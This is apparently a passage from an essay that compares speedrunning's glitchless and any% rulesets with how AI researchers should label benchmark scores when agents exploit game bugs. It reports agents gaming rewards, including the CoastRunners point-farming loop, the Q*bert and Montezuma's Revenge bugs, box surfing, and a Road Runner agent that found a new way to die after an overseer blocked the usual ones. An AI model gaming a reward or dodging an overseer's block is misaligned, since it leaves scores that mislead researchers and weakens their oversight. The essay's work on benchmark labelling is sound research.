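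An early glitchless ruleset, for *Ocarina of Time* on ZeldaSpeedRuns, appears above a leaderboard of runs from 2013 to 2018. It bans some techniques, such as the superslide, and some results, such as crossing the desert as a child, regardless of how the player achieves them. A runner may die deliberately to restart somewhere more convenient (a deathwarp), but may not die on a switch to avoid pushing a block onto it. The default for any questionable technique not on the list is that it is probably illegal.

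Mixing techniques with results caused trouble when a runner discovered Gate Skip. Kotaku Australia reports that in this trick, Link uses a bomb to launch himself off a high platform, then slashes his sword in midair and clears a gate he shouldn't be able to pass as a child, which saves four to five minutes. Neither the bomb nor the slash was on the existing list of glitches, but some runners thought the result changed the category as much as a glitch would. Makai, who held second place, said that Japanese players judged both the technique and the result, while Western players judged only the technique.

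The community ended up with two sets of rules. The version that SwordlessLink copied from speedrun.com, the main leaderboard site, in February 2023 says that there is a "gray area" in defining a glitch and that the rules are imperfect. Its principle for Glitchless Any% is "If the means are not a glitch, neither are the ends," which means that a runner may use legal moves to skip any part of the game, however important.

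Runners may go out of bounds, but they may not clip, which means pushing through a solid wall. They may pass through a surface that is solid on only one side if they approach it from the back. In SwordlessLink's run, Link climbs a mountain along the seams at the edge of the level, and gets into a temple by using bombs to jump along the outside of the map.

Applying the list sometimes requires knowing the game's code. A runner can kill the boss Bongo Bongo early by dropping a bomb from the room above. The boss starts so far below that the game hasn't yet run its update code, so the areas where it can take damage are still at the default coordinates 0, 0, 0, and the bomb hits them there. The list bans using objects that haven't updated since loading, so SwordlessLink fights the boss normally, even though the bomb would have looked like clever play to a viewer.

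Glitchless All Main Quests is the stricter category. It bans going out of bounds and requires the runner to finish all eight main dungeons, among other tasks. According to SwordlessLink, it is probably closer to what most people imagine as a glitch-free run. Whether a technique is allowed can depend on its result. For example, runners may use Link's brief invincibility after taking damage to avoid further damage, but not to skip a puzzle.

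The boundary has also moved over time. The early list banned the hover boost, which uses a pair of boots to keep the speed gained from an explosion, and allowed Link to open underwater chests in Iron Boots. By 2023, the Glitchless Any% rules had reversed both decisions. The category names have changed too. Ricksand found glitchless subcategories called Any% and Any% Unrestricted in the 2020 rules.

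"Glitchless" is not a fixed standard that researchers could simply adopt, because the rules differ between Zelda games. The glitchless rules for *Majora's Mask* that Eumeus14 copied from speedrun.com in *Submission #9546* ban going out of bounds, walking on seams, skipping cutscenes and the recoil jump, in which Link blocks damage in midair to break out of a backflip. Glitchless Any% for *Ocarina of Time* allows the recoil jump and out-of-bounds play.

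The boundary varies even between communities that play the same game. The Standard ruleset for racing a version of *Ocarina of Time* with shuffled items bans damage boosts, according to the OoT Randomizer Wiki. An alternative ruleset allows any non-glitch technique and one named glitch, the ground jump, because the recoil jump would otherwise be too hard for many players. Under its detailed rules, players should assume that an unlisted technique is legal unless it breaks an explicit ban, which is the opposite of the early *Ocarina* list's default.

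### Code as scenery, and code as physics

Voting produces usable rules but no reason to allow one trick and ban another. Several philosophers and game scholars have looked for a principle that would provide one.

*A Practiced Practice* (Scully-Blaker, 2014) separates implicit rules, which ordinary players assume from how the game world looks, from explicit rules, which are what the code permits. For example, "Link can't pass through doors" is an implicit rule. The explicit rule is that he usually can't, but a well-timed sidestep followed by a jump takes him through one particular door. This distinction is a reply to people who call speedrunners cheats, because nobody can break an explicit rule.

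He then divides runs into two kinds. In a finesse run, the player acts like an extreme version of the designers' ideal player, as in a *Super Mario Bros.* run of 4 minutes and 58 seconds. In a deconstructive run, the player uses glitches to break the game's planned sequence. His example is a *Super Mario 64* run finished in 6 minutes and 41 seconds with no stars, though the game normally requires 70.

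Exploits fit neither kind. Ricksand points out that an ideal player wouldn't die on purpose or run across lava to save time, yet both use mechanics that work as intended. He also doubts that anyone can say what an average player assumes about a fantasy world. In one dungeon in *Ocarina of Time*, Link must walk through solid-looking walls to make progress. The boat in *CoastRunners* also fits neither kind, since it used no known glitch but didn't race like an ideal player.

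Hemmingsen (2020), in *Code is Law*, treats code as the physics of a speedrun instead of its rulebook. He draws a comparison with the Fosbury Flop, the backward high jump. Dick Fosbury broke no rule when he introduced it, and he jumped under the same gravity as his rivals. Similarly, a runner who passes through a wall has found a new use for the game's physics. On this view, programmers are like the builders of a swimming pool, who don't decide which strokes win races. This fits runners' habit of going back to old versions of a game.

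Cheat codes are a problem for this view. They are part of the program, so the physics permits them, but speedrunning communities ban them. Hemmingsen considers whether they are banned because they reduce the skill needed, then notes that some legal glitches remove just as much of the challenge. In *Sonic the Hedgehog*, runners can't use a code to choose the level, but they can use a glitch that takes Sonic from near the start of a level to its end. He also can't explain the ban by saying that cheat codes lie outside normal play, because runners may save and reset in the middle of a run.

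Hemmingsen argues that speedrunning is fundamentally about subverting what the programmers intended. A cheat code makes the game easier in a way they planned, while a glitch does so in a way they didn't. This fits the bans well, but it makes intention important again, after he has argued that programmers have no authority over the runners. He suggests in a footnote that an intended glitch is arguably closer to a cheat. If a programmer revealed in an interview that a gap in a wall was deliberate, a record that relied on it could then lose its standing, although neither the run nor the code had changed.

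Another difficulty is arbitrary code execution, in which players trick the console into running instructions they supply. Hemmingsen compares using a glitch to reading a book's chapters in the wrong order, and hacking to changing the words. GamesRadar+'s *Legend of Zelda* describes a run of *The Wind Waker* that seems to do both. The player takes a carefully framed picture of a bush with an in-game camera. The game later misreads the picture as a memory address, which leads through Link's position to the inputs of three extra controllers. Those inputs contain the instruction to show the credits.

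The run took 17 minutes and 34 seconds, against an any% record of 43:49, but it was not on the leaderboard at the time of the report. Even any% needs decisions about what counts, and runners were still debating whether a player could set up the extra controllers beforehand and whether reaching the credits this way counted as beating the game. Similar warps were already standard in *Ocarina of Time* any%.

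Hemmingsen is most persuasive on why the separate records can coexist. He says that "glitchless" means "selectively excluding certain glitches", usually to keep challenges that runners enjoy, and the *Ocarina* lists support this. When a glitch cut *Grand Theft Auto: Vice City* runs from about 53 minutes to 12, runners created a category without it and kept the faster times valid. He compares this to swimming, where breaststroke kept its own events after the front crawl proved faster.

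### Rules, agreements and purposes

Ricksand applies three theories from the philosophy of sport to the same problem. Formalism holds that a game's rules define it completely. Treating a video game's code as its rules has the advantage that no one has to guess what the designers intended, and it allows deliberate death and bomb jumps. But it also allows everything else the code permits, including clipping and cheat codes, so a glitchless category would have nothing to forbid.

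Conventionalism avoids this by looking at what players have agreed. Just as two basketball teams may agree to change the rules, runners may agree to ban clips, allow deathwarps and skip side quests. The *Ocarina* community sets its rules this way. Ricksand objects that conventionalism makes the rules arbitrary, since the same run could set a record one year and be void the next. The hover boost is a real example of such a change.

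The objection is less serious for record-keeping than it sounds, because a dated list lets anyone see which rules a run followed. It matters more when players disagree about whether to change the list. In the Gate Skip dispute, appealing to the existing agreement did not help, because neither side thought it had settled the matter.

Under interpretivism, whether a technique is allowed depends on what the game is for and which skills it is meant to test. This gives a reason to ban cheat codes that make the hero invincible in a game about avoiding damage. But most games are not about finishing as fast as possible, so applying interpretivism strictly would count against speedrunning itself. Ricksand considers applying it to one mechanic at a time and finds that it still excludes too much. For example, death in *Ocarina of Time* is a punishment that players should avoid, so using it for transport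 would not be allowed.

He also compares exploits to strategic fouls, in which a basketball player openly breaks a rule and accepts the penalty because it helps the team. A runner who kills Link to move him also accepts a loss for an advantage. A runner who clips through a wall is more like a cheat trying to avoid detection, since the trick works by bypassing the code that checks for walls.

This captures something about the two cases, but doesn't work as a general rule. Many exploits involve no penalty, and if we defended them because they take skill, we would rule out easy moves that nobody minds, such as using the item in *Devil May Cry* that kills every enemy on the screen.

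### What is true in Hyrule

Ricksand's own principle comes from the philosophy of fiction. A glitchless run may use a mechanic if, and only if, its use doesn't contradict what is true in the story's fictional world. The run may depart freely from the story itself. Players may visit the dungeons out of order, for example, because no natural law of Hyrule, the game's setting, requires a particular order.

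The bomb jump easily qualifies as glitchless. Explosions push people in Hyrule, so a bomb may push Link across a gap even if the designers never imagined it.

Deliberate death is harder to judge, and Ricksand doesn't apply his principle to it. If the hero's revival at a fixed place is part of the game's world, then dying to get there is legal. If the revival is only a convenience for the player, the principle doesn't seem to apply, because nothing has happened in Hyrule. Saving, quitting and reloading to move Link is a clearer example, since switching off a program is not an event in the story. The question doesn't arise under the early list's voted rules, which allow both deliberate death and reloading.

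Clipping fails Ricksand's principle because Hyrule's ordinary walls are solid in the fiction. Passing through walls in the dungeon of illusions remains legal because the fiction makes them passable. The principle would probably also ban passing through the back of a one-sided door, which the 2023 rules allow. Ricksand accepts that his principle would void many existing runs, but he thinks the change is worthwhile because the present lists depend on changing votes. Runners who had spent years on those categories would lose a great deal.

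He prefers to ask what a hypothetical designer, inferred from the game itself, would have meant, which would help with old Atari games whose makers are hard to reach. By that standard, Warren Davis's opinion of the *Q\*bert* port would matter less than the game's rule that a finished pyramid leads to a new one. The method is less useful for the ship in *Beam Rider* that hovered between lanes, because the game gives few clues about whether a ship should be able to stop there.

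Ricksand concedes that his principle offers no guidance for abstract games, which is a serious limit here because many games that agents play have hardly any fiction. Nothing about the world of *Tetris* could make pausing forever legal or illegal. *Q\*bert* is somewhere in between. Falling off the pyramid costs a life, so jumping off beside Coily without losing one contradicts how that world works. It is much less clear what the fiction implies about a pyramid that keeps blinking.

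Points cause a more general problem, because they usually aren't part of the fictional world either. A boat in a lagoon could circle and hit targets all day without contradicting anything in that world, so the principle would permit most point-farming loops, as would a list of banned glitches.

### Five agent behaviours under speedrunning rules

The table applies the rules to five cases from research. The verdicts are inferences from those rules, not decisions by any community or judge.

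| Behaviour | Any%: likely verdict | Glitchless: likely verdict | TASVideos: likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CoastRunners* loop | Legal, but the boat never finishes, so it gets no time | The same, as there is no known glitch | No time in a race; illegal in score attack as an endless loop |
| *Q\*bert*'s blinking pyramid | Legal, but useful only if the goal is a score | Illegal | Legal as a game bug, unless the ban on endless scoring loops applies |
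| Treasure room curse | Legal if the fault is in the game, but the agent can't leave the room | Illegal | Legal unless it proves to be an emulator bug; probably illegal in score attack as an endless loop |
| Score rollover | Nothing to judge, because the clock measures the run | Nothing to judge, because the player has used no glitch | In a score category, judges would need to count each rollover |
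| Box surfing | Legal | Legal if only techniques matter; doubtful if results matter too | Legal, as no emulator is involved |

Any% rules assume that the game has an ending or that players have agreed on one. New pyramids keep appearing in *Q\*bert*, so a community would have to choose a goal before the first column would be useful. The blinking pyramid would be extremely valuable if the goal were a maximum score, as in the tool-assisted *Seaquest* runs, but triggering the bug would ruin a run whose goal was to complete five pyramids.

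Score rollover doesn't really belong with the others, because no player would receive the wrapper's false penalty. It is more like a measurement error than a trick, and researchers should correct it in every category.

Whether a glitchless category would allow box surfing depends on whether its rules cover means or results, the question that split the *Ocarina* community. Grabbing a box and moving are both legal, so a rule about means would allow seekers to combine them, but a rule about results might not, because the seeker ends up riding a box over the ground with nothing pushing it. Ricksand's principle would also ban surfing if the arena represents a physical world, though a game of hide-and-seek with no story may be too abstract for the principle to apply.

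### What researchers could borrow

Speedrunners choose a goal, such as reaching the credits or finishing all the main quests, and separately choose which techniques to forbid. Research papers often combine these two choices. Banning glitches wouldn't affect an agent that farms points without using a bug, so that agent needs a different goal, which in *CoastRunners* could be finishing the race. If an agent finds the bug that makes the pyramid blink in *Q\*bert*, a researcher who wants to measure ordinary play needs to forbid the technique.

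The habit of keeping both glitched and glitchless results is also worth copying, and some researchers already come close. Garmulewicz and colleagues left games with the bug out of their *Montezuma's Revenge* mean but kept one as the maximum score. The two numbers effectively belong to different categories. If the table had labelled the first "no known bugs" and the second "any means", readers could have seen from the table alone that the two shouldn't be compared.

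Keeping the unrestricted result also helps later researchers recognise the same bug in their own runs. Deleting it would make the benchmark look cleaner but hide a bug that other agents may still use.

Labels work only if everyone can read the list of banned glitches. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, the list might ban the treasure room curse and the middle-room bug but allow players to wait for the key to return. Each entry would describe how to trigger the behaviour, the evidence that the fault is in the ROM, and how to recognise it in a log. The list would also need a date and a default rule for new discoveries. The benchmark's maintainers would be a natural choice to keep it, since Farama already publishes the sticky-action setting for each version of its Atari environments.

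Researchers, like runners, face an awkward choice between banning techniques and banning results. Mhammedi and Cohan have used both kinds of rule. Their limit on consecutive gems bans a result, while their detector for the middle-room bug comes closer to banning a technique. The limit is easier to apply but less precise.

When researchers discover a new bug, they could do as speedrunners do and add a category or update the list without deleting old scores. An agent from 2018 might then keep its unrestricted record but lose its place in the restricted table. The change would be easier to check if the original team had saved the agent's inputs.

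### Where the comparison breaks down

A speedrunner chooses a category before starting, but researchers often discover they need one only after seeing an agent's score. They can then choose the category that makes their agent look best, even without meaning to. Choosing late also makes a glitchless score hard to interpret, because an agent trained with the bug available had no incentive to learn another route.

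The *Q\*bert* network shows how large this effect can be. Leaving out its eight near-million games would cut its average to roughly 2,100 points, but this would be a poor estimate of how well the same method could play without the bug. The lower average mostly measures how the network scores when it fails to perform a trick it relies on, whereas a human runner barred from using the trick would practise something else.

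The team's second-best network would be a fairer entry in a restricted category. Somebody would still have to check that it didn't repeatedly jump off the pyramid beside Coily, because that is also a glitch. The best solution would be to publish the ban first and train new agents under it, though this would take more computing time than relabelling old results.

Bans are generally harder to enforce on agents in training than on human runners. Under the *Ocarina* rules, players are expected to use common sense and ask a moderator if they aren't sure whether something is a clip. An agent in training isn't guided by the spirit of the category and tries whatever the software allows. Saunders and colleagues' *Road Runner* agent found a new way to die after an overseer blocked the usual ones. A ban for agents therefore needs code that detects each banned technique and people who keep watching for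 workarounds.

Speedrunners also race to an ending, while most of these agents play for points. Scoring loops are much less of a problem in speedrunning, because a player who keeps circling to collect coins only loses time. A glitch that skips to the credits saves at most the time the rest of the run would have taken, whereas one that gives points repeatedly can keep raising an agent's score until the time limit.

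Researchers could remove some of this difference by measuring the time to a goal, such as leaving the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*. The *CoastRunners* boat would then get no result. But many agents never reach such a goal, and measuring time would not show which of them came closer. Researchers would also have to report the share of games that reach the goal, and perhaps the score.

Finally, runners usually know which tricks they are using. SwordlessLink could name each technique, explain why it was legal, and consult an expert when its legality was unclear. An agent can use an unnamed glitch that its own developers haven't noticed. "Glitchless" is therefore too strong a label for an agent's score. "No known bugs", with a date and a link to the bug list, would be more accurate.

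The same agent may also use a bug in one game and play normally in the next, so the label should apply to each test game rather than to the agent. This is extra work, but a laboratory with full logs can search all of its test games again whenever somebody adds a bug to the list, while speedrunning moderators often have only a video to judge.
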